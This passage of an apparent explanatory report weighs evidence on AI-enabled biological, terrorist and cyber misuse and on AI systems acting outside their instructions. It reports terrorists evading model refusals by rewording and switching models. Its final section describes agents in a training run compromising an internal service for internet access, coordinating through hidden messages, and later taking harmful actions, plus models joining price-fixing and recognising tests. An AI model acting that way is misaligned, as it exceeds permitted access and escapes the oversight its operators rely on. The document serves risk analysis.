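We can't tell from the ratio of 4.16 how accurate the novices became, because accuracy could have risen from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues describe the largest gain on any single question set as about fourfold, so the pooled figure probably overstates the typical gain. Ten people supplied most of the answers to the written questions, some volunteers had experience testing models or writing prompts, and a few found some of the questions online. But even the bottom of the interval is a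 large effect, and these flaws would have to be serious to explain all of it.

### Two trials at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

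If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. After a second attempt, the total number of successes with AI was four out of five. The paper reports three out of five without AI, but the successes it describes add up to two.

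Romero-Severson and colleagues studied ten people to find out whether such a trial was feasible, and didn't expect the results to settle the matter. They recommend that future trials concentrate on how people use AI and where they go wrong. For example, when they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial 15 times as large in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran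 without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five harmless tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three "core" tasks.

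| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial was well run. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI. Only four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues also fixed the main question in advance, which left little room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

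### How much can nine successes show?

On the main measure, nine people succeeded, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The slightly lower rate with AI is therefore no evidence that AI reduced people's chances of success.

Hong and colleagues compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that the AI group would have had at least as many successes as it did if AI made no difference. That probability was 0.76. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the probability is below 0.05. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, or about 17% of its members, to reach significance.

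A trial's *power* is its probability of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Specialists who forecast the result also expected more successes and a larger effect than the trial found. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success (raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%), they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds (raising the rate to about 17%), the chance would have been 73%.

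A rough calculation shows how large an effect the trial could reliably detect. The difference between two groups of *n* people with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ varies by luck with a standard error of

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

Suppose AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to 21.6%. With 76 people in each group, the standard error is

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.216 × 0.784) / 76] = 0.055, or 5.5 points.

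To count as significant in a one-sided test, the observed difference must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 9 points. If the true difference is 15 points, the observed one will exceed 9 points about 85% of the time, or slightly less often under the exact test, which is a little stricter. The trial could therefore reliably detect a gain of about 15 points, which would have more than tripled the success rate, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

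The confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a 9.9-point decrease to a 6.9-point increase. An increase of 6.9 points would raise the rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, so AI might have doubled it, which would also double the expected harm in the basic formula. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold uplift from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence against a twofold one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

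An easier task would also have helped in Active Site's trial, where the core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone finished. But the Los Alamos task was too easy, because people could mostly complete it without AI, which left little room for improvement. Trials are most informative at a difficulty somewhere between these two, and researchers can't be sure where that is until they have watched novices try.

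### Progress short of the finish

Counting only the people who finished everything leaves out most of what happened during the eight weeks. Cell culture gives a clearer comparison because more than half of participants completed it. In the AI group 69% succeeded, against 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widened to 80% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). That P-value deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks individually without adjusting for it. With four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one P-value that low about one time in ten.

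Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the control group. Anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task shows up again at every later step. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, when luck alone would produce a run that good about once in 180,000 tries. Hong and colleagues found suggestive evidence of a benefit when they modelled how far each person got, estimating an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

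To estimate the size of the effect, they then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with weak starting assumptions to give a probability for each possible effect. In this model, the results of each task inform the estimates for the others, and differences in skill between participants are accounted for. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

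These estimates draw on far more data than nine successes, but they depend on the tasks being similar enough that results on one are informative about another. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should carry less weight than one they had planned in advance.

An analyst could now replace an assumed uplift with a measured one. In the invented example where 20 groups cause an expected 100 casualties a year, an uplift of 1.32 gives 132 casualties, with an interval of 69 to 235. But this still assumes that AI affects only the laboratory work and that attackers would get the same uplift as the volunteers.

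### Why did the advantage shrink in the laboratory?

Zhang et al. and Hong et al. published their results in the same month and tested models of the same generation, but Zhang et al. found a large effect and Hong et al. found a small one or none. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the lowest value in Zhang et al.'s interval (2.63) is just above the highest value in Hong et al.'s interval for a typical laboratory task (2.62).

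The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, but it only partly fits Active Site's results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to show on video than to describe in text. The results for the individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers expected novices to struggle with cell culture, which depends on skills traditionally learned from a teacher. Most novices managed it, even without AI, and the AI group had its biggest lead on this task. Far fewer people completed the second core task, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right design and materials, the kind of problem on which AI might be expected to help most.

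On that task the models often gave wrong advice. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, newer models may already have removed part of it, and the 2025 result would understate what novices can do now. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that takes this view, on the grounds that researchers overstate the importance of tacit knowledge and that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. But novices may not be able to follow accurate guidance, and finding out would take another laboratory trial.

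The novices may also have used AI badly. Forty per cent of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask a model what has gone wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have failed to get the right answer from the model or rejected it. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but a determined attacker could spend much longer learning.

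Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who used AI more did better at cell culture, which seems to count against this explanation. But their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit, and people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit of asking. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

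Another possibility is that written tests are poor proxies for how well a model can help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language and supply a list of possible answers. A novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem and describe it before a model can help, and may not recognise a bad answer. Trained researchers may find these steps easier, which could also explain why they have reported good results from working with AI.

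The laboratory trial is a proxy too. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. But they couldn't work on the tasks at home or ask anyone online for help, and they had only eight weeks. These conditions affected both groups, so we can't tell whether AI would make more or less difference to a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

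These explanations are compatible, and the trials can't separate them. Analysts also can't average the two results, because planning and laboratory work are different stages of an attack. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 6% chance of completing the laboratory work, or 1.2% overall. If AI raises these chances to 80% and 8%, the overall chance becomes 6.4%, more than five times as high. But if the attacker already had a 90% chance of producing a sound plan, AI could raise it to 100% at most, and the overall chance would rise from 5.4% to at most 8%, about one and a half times as high. The fourfold gain on a computer therefore makes a large difference only if planning is a bottleneck.

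The figures for laboratory work don't apply to cyberattacks, because a model can carry out many of the steps itself, as AISI's tests on simulated networks have shown. An attacker's lack of practical skill is therefore much less of a barrier.

### Novices or experts?

Both laboratory trials tested novices, and many developers' thresholds also refer to novices. One objection is that experts matter more. Some of the people behind past biological attacks were trained scientists. Experts also know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already have the practical skills, so a better model would probably help them first. If developers wait until novices succeed in a laboratory, the warning may come too late.

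There is some evidence that experts benefit. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy improved more for biologists than for students, although neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote protocols. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though none of the protocols was fully viable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, with Claude Opus 4.5, experts with AI did nearly twice as well as experts without it. Anthropic was testing its own models in both trials and measured written work, so the results may overstate how much AI would help experts at the bench, as written tests seem to have done for novices.

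Chan and colleagues expect the kind of help AI gives to vary with skill. They think specialists, who already have the basic competence, will mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. They also think people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect of AI, but none of their participants had much experience.

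The main reply to the objection is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one American in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to, whatever their education. That is about 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. The experts' chance of success would therefore have to rise 1,500 times as much as the novices' to add as many successful attacks. If AI raised the experts' chance from 10% to 40%, it would add as many successful attacks as raising the novices' chance by 0.02 percentage points, or one extra success in every 5,000 attempts.

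The comparison assumes that the wish to cause mass harm is equally common in both groups, but nobody has tested this. It also leaves out any difference in how much damage an expert and a novice would do. And if novices always fail at some essential step, even millions of them would not increase the risk.

The argument from numbers also makes novice trials less reassuring. If a gain of 0.02 points among novices is enough to matter, a trial that can reliably detect only gains of 15 points or more can't rule it out, and neither could a trial ten times the size. A null result shows that most novices would still fail, but enough might succeed that the risk isn't negligible.

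A trial of experts would have more successes to compare than a trial of the same number of novices, because more experts would complete a difficult task. But experts differ greatly in experience, which makes it harder to form two similar groups. A crossover trial could avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a comparable task without it, as Zhang and colleagues' ten non-scientists did. None of the nine trials public by mid-2026 used this design with experts in a laboratory, and neither of the two laboratory trials used a model released in 2026.

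## What does the record of real attacks and misuse show?

Trials measure how much AI improves people's chance of success. Analysts need records of real attackers to learn how many people attempt attacks, how often they try, what stops them and how much harm they do. There are few such records for biological weapons because attacks are so rare. Cyberattacks are common, but the records seldom show what difference AI made.

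### Biological attacks before AI

Analysts of biological terrorism most often discuss Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it a key data point because there are so few others. The cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, and it wanted to kill large numbers of people, but its biological programme failed. In 1993, for instance, members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo, but they used a strain found in animal vaccines, and no one is known to have caught the disease. Two years later the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports 14 deaths, while The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports 13 deaths and thousands of injuries.

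Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, some of them on death row. He thought the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes needed different kinds of skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports him saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while someone with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. But chemical weapons weren't easy for the cult either, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties it had with both.

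The cult also blundered when it released the sarin. According to Transformer, the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands of people, but its members used a much cruder method. Most tests of AI and biological weapons cover the design and production of a pathogen, so they would miss a model that mainly helped plan the release.

It is hard to say whether a chatbot would have helped Aum's biological programme succeed. Active Site's trial found that chatbots gave novices no large benefit, but some of Aum's members had training.

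We know so much about Aum because it killed people and the police then investigated. A group that bought some equipment, failed and gave up may have left no record. Suppose analysts know of ten attempts, one of them successful, while another 90 groups gave up unnoticed. The recorded success rate is 10%, but the true rate is 1%. Missing those 90 attempts doesn't change the estimate of baseline risk, because ten attempts at 10% and a hundred at 1% both produce one success. But it does lead analysts to underestimate the uplift from AI. If AI adds five percentage points to every group's chance of success, analysts who rely on the record will expect half an extra success, when the true figure is five.

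The record is even less useful for estimating how much harm a successful attack does. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people. Suppose that one successful attack in a thousand started an epidemic that killed a million. The average would be at least 1,000 deaths per successful attack, but a record of 20 successful attacks would have only a 2% chance of including such an epidemic. An analyst who averaged the deaths in the record would almost certainly get far too low a figure.

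### What can quiet years rule out?

There is no known case of a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To see how reassuring that is, suppose that such attacks happen independently, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The probability of no attacks in *n* years is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which *n* quiet years would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

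e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

For four years without an attack, the limit is 3/4, or about 0.75 attacks a year. The record therefore rules out only rates higher than that, and most people who worry about such attacks expect a much lower rate.

Even at an alarming rate of one attack every ten years, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in four years. If AI had doubled that rate, the chance would be 45%. Four years without an attack are therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the risk. It would take 30 years without an attack to rule out rates above one a decade.

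The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when models improve every few months. If only the past year's models are good enough to matter, the relevant record is one year long and the upper limit is three attacks a year. The record may effectively be even shorter, since anyone who began planning an attack with one of those models may not have finished.

Longer records are more informative. After Aum's attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these predictions about 25 years after the cult was active, and no such attack had taken place in the United States. If the forecasters meant a 90% chance of an attack there within ten years, the chance of 25 years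 without one was 0.1^2.5, or 0.3%, so they were almost certainly wrong about the rate. If they meant a 50% chance, it was 0.5^2.5, or 18%, and they may have been unlucky.

### Many people could, but few do

American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Many more people have advanced skills in biology than 25 years ago, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. If hardly anyone wants to, an AI model that helps more people gain the skills may not lead to many more attacks.

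Terrorists also have easier ways to kill. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. A group that can get rifles has little reason to spend years on a pathogen that may not work. That would change only if an AI model made the pathogen much easier to produce.

In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries instead about malicious but otherwise average people who would gain from AI the expertise they now lack. We can infer little about them from the restraint of biologists, because anyone who finishes a doctorate has shown years of patience, has a career to lose, and works among colleagues who might notice something odd.

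Even if biologists were typical of everyone else, their record would be too short to predict how often other people would attack if they had the same ability. Suppose that the United States has had 200,000 people with biology PhDs throughout the 25 years since the anthrax letters, and that none of them has carried out a deadlier attack. That is no attacks in five million person-years, so the upper limit is 3/5,000,000, or 0.6 attacks per million people per year. If AI gave the same ability to 300 million people who were no more inclined than biologists to use it, the upper limit would be 180 attacks a year. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 180, and nobody has the data to narrow that range.

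### Terrorists who already use AI

Conventional terrorism is common enough to study directly. But until recently, researchers learned about terrorists' use of AI mainly from traces in online forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Terrorists post propaganda publicly and plan attacks privately, so these traces would make AI look like a propaganda tool even if they also used it for other purposes.

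Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in north-east Nigeria for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Sources disagree on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026.

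The former members said both factions used commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, fix weapons, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders and supplied laptops. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people that took commanders' questions and passed back the answers. Most of this use dates from 2024.

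Refusals slowed these teams down but didn't stop them. The teams reworded questions, changed accounts and moved between models. ASIS International also cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism, in which models refused 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. If refusals were independent, someone who put a question to three models would get at least one answer 1 − 0.57³ = 81% of the time. Models probably tend to refuse the same questions, so the true figure is likely lower, and some of the answers would be useless. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since 2024, and Juelich did not assess the latest ones.

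Her study is good evidence that at least one large terrorist organisation uses AI routinely. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke had criticised the assumption that terrorists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully, calling it a form of technological determinism. Boko Haram seems to be an exception to their argument, although a single group can't show how common such exceptions are. Interviewees may also have exaggerated, or been wrong about why an attack succeeded. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

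Other researchers collect individual cases. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found a notable rise in plots in which the plotters had used AI for research and planning. They could include only plots that became public and in which someone discovered the AI use. Investigators have become more likely to search a suspect's chatbot history, so the number of known cases would have risen somewhat even if terrorists' use of AI had stayed the same.

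### Cybercrime

The largest study of ordinary cybercriminals suggests that AI has changed cybercrime less than the headlines imply. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for terms such as "GPT" and "prompt", and found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

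They found a lot of curiosity about AI but little disruption. People used AI mainly for spam websites, romance scams and other schemes that were already highly automated. Skilled programmers used it to check errors and look things up. Beginners had little use for it because they could already download ready-made attack scripts. Members talked excitedly about "Dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone described a useful result. After 2024, members complained that it was hard to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week.

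Hughes and colleagues also showed by accident how easily a sample can mislead. They used a language model to select 2,603 threads about AI-assisted programming and hacking, fewer than 3% of the total. Those threads were longer and more detailed than the ones chosen at random, and on their own would have given what the researchers call a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum members do. Any collection of cases chosen because they involve AI has the same problem.

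The forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about invitation-only gangs or government hackers. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed those groups, tools and tutorials would have begun to appear on the open forums. That is reasonable for criminals who sell services to one another, but not for spy agencies, which have no reason to advertise. The data also end in December 2025, before the models that beat AISI's hardened network. Rapid7's later report, *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), still found criminals using AI mainly to speed up routine tasks, with less interest in autonomous hacking than expected. This finding is more credible because Rapid7 sells security products and would benefit from a more frightening conclusion.

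AI developers can see misuse that forum researchers can't, because attackers type their requests into the developers' own systems. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* contrasts this case with the forum data. In November Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. According to Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic said the AI coordinated widely available tools to achieve greater scale but used no new techniques, and a published rebuttal pointed to a high failure rate.

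These cases show that attackers can use AI for serious intrusions, but not how often they do. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. If it reports twice as many cases next year, misuse may have doubled, its detection may have improved, or attackers may have moved to Claude from another company's model. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. An AI developer may have the same incentive, since a dramatic case shows off its model and its monitoring, but it also has reasons to keep quiet about failures. The figures here exclude incidents in which AI agents attacked systems without anyone telling them to.

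### The 80% that MIT withdrew

In April 2025 a working paper appeared to supply the missing share of attacks. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) said that 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 were AI-driven. In such attacks, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers worked at either MIT's business school or Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

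In October, security researchers said that the paper counted an attack as AI-driven if the gang behind it was known to use AI for anything. By that rule, all of a gang's attacks would count if it had once used a chatbot to translate an email. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, also pointed out that none of the US government advisories the paper cited as evidence mentions AI. MIT removed the paper from its website and said that a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

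Kevin Beaumont, the critic who did most to bring this about, argued that people who respond to ransomware attacks keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His evidence is much better than the paper's, but it doesn't quite prove that claim. If a criminal used a chatbot to write the email that stole the password, the investigator would still record a stolen password. Insurers can divide ransomware claims by the number of policies to get a proper base rate for attacks on their customers, but they too can seldom tell from a claim whether the attacker used AI.

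### Who is counted, and out of how many?

To turn a count into a rate, analysts need a denominator, the total from which the cases came. The table shows what each source provides.

| Source | Counted | Missed | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juelich's interviews | 27 former members of two Boko Haram factions | Current members and other groups | None, as she did not sample terrorist groups in general |
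| Broekaert and Webber | Public plots with known AI use | Secret plots, and AI use that nobody found | All terrorist plots, number unknown |
| Hughes and colleagues | Open forum and chat threads | Closed groups, private messages, governments | Threads mentioning AI-related terms, which are not crimes |
| Anthropic's threat reports | Misuse detected on its own service | Undetected misuse and other companies' models | All misuse of AI, amount unknown |
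| Siegel and colleagues (withdrawn) | Attacks by gangs said to use AI | Unrecorded attacks | About 2,800 recorded incidents |
| Incident responders and insurers | Attacks on their clients | Victims who handle attacks alone | Clients or policies, often known but confidential |

Only the withdrawn paper could produce a percentage of real attacks, and it did so by counting the wrong thing.

### Did AI make the attacks worse?

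Even a correct percentage of attacks involving AI would not show that AI had caused any of them. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025. Suppose that a third of adults use chatbots, that attackers use them at the same rate, and that AI has no effect on terrorism. About 15 of the 45 attacks would still involve an attacker who used AI. If two-thirds of adults used chatbots a year later and the number of attacks stayed the same, that figure would rise to 30, and a newspaper could truthfully report that AI-assisted attacks had doubled.

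It is hard to know what the attackers would have done without AI. Forum users who ask a chatbot about an error message would otherwise have looked it up. One former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich that the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it then learned from AI to send smaller units. It might have learned the same thing from the losses. The foreign networks that spread AI training to the group also pass on drone and weapons skills, so a faction that improved after a visit from the trainers may have learned more from them than from AI.

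Another former member said that the group's bombs became more powerful after it followed AI's advice on their design. This is stronger evidence because it compares the same group's weapons before and after. But he was speaking from memory, and nobody has compared his group with a similar one that improved its bombs without AI.

Trends in the number of attacks don't settle the question either. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that attacks by the Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the two factions, rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. But terrorism worldwide fell to its lowest level in a decade while AI use was spreading, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge*. Anyone who attributes the group's rise in attacks to AI would need a reason not to attribute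 the global decline to it too. Wars, borders and governments affect both trends. In Pakistan, the country most affected by terrorism in 2025, the newspaper attributes the increase partly to the Taliban's return to power in neighbouring Afghanistan.

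## What evidence is there on AI systems acting outside their instructions?

To assess the risk of an AI system taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, analysts need to estimate how often the system acts outside its instructions, under what conditions, and with what consequences. They don't need to estimate how many attackers there are or how often they try, as they would for misuse, because the harm can happen when someone gives the system an ordinary task, such as filling in a spreadsheet.

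Data on AI systems acting outside their instructions are in one respect easier to collect than data on human misuse. Terrorist groups leave few records, but a developer can keep a transcript of everything an AI agent does. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. The developer can count all the runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, and so calculate how often something does. Records of human misuse usually lack the total needed for that calculation.

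Some of the evidence comes from staged tests, in which evaluators give a model a reason and an opportunity to break a rule and see whether it does. Some comes from unplanned behaviour that developers notice while training, testing or using a model for another purpose. The rest comes from unplanned behaviour that reached other people's systems. Until 2026, researchers argued mainly about the staged tests.

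### Staged tests and their critics

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business and gave reasons for doing so, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Evaluators can run a test like this hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, without harming anyone. But because they choose the situation, the result can't show how often such situations arise in practice.

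The strongest criticism of this research came from AISI, which runs such tests itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

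Washoe, a chimpanzee, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a compound word, or she may have named two things in front of her. To judge which is more likely, we would need to know how many meaningless pairs of signs she also made. A transcript in which a model seems to plot against its developer is hard to interpret for the same reason. If it is the most striking of a thousand, it shows that the behaviour is possible but not that it is typical. A model trained on human stories may also write "I must hide this" because stories often continue that way. And if nobody has specified what would count as evidence against scheming, almost any bad behaviour can be interpreted as scheming.

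One reply is that a risk assessment doesn't need a theory of the model's mind. If an agent deletes a company's records, the company has lost them whether the agent was scheming or had misread its instructions, and counting such actions over many runs avoids relying on anecdotes. This works for situations evaluators have tested, but predicting what a model will do in other situations requires some theory of why it misbehaved, which Summerfield and colleagues found missing.

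### When a model recognises a test

Staged tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, warns that testing before release is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise that researchers are studying them (as cited in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*).

Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for years without an attack gives a 95% upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, on its rate of misbehaviour. Now suppose the model recognised 270 of those runs as tests and would have behaved well in them regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 30 runs are informative, so the limit rises to 3/30, or 10%. Evaluators often can't make this correction, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces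 as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of one of its 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On a real network, they might have held back, or they might have wrongly stated that it was simulated and carried on, as Claude Mythos 5 had done in the original incident.

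Results from different staged tests can also seem to conflict. OpenAI says its own evaluations show that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI was describing an overall tendency and AISI one kind of situation. An analyst would need to know how common that situation is to combine them.

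### Early warnings

In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to compromise an internal service to get internet access. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and agents were leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI describes this in its technical report on the events that followed.

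An internal team noticed some of this activity in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call told them they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI had relevant data two months before the attack, but its senior incident staff had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

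Short reviews before release are poorly suited to finding this behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting staff use it more widely, and the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a review of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of catching it, while 100,000 runs of ordinary work will almost certainly produce it.

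### The attack on Hugging Face

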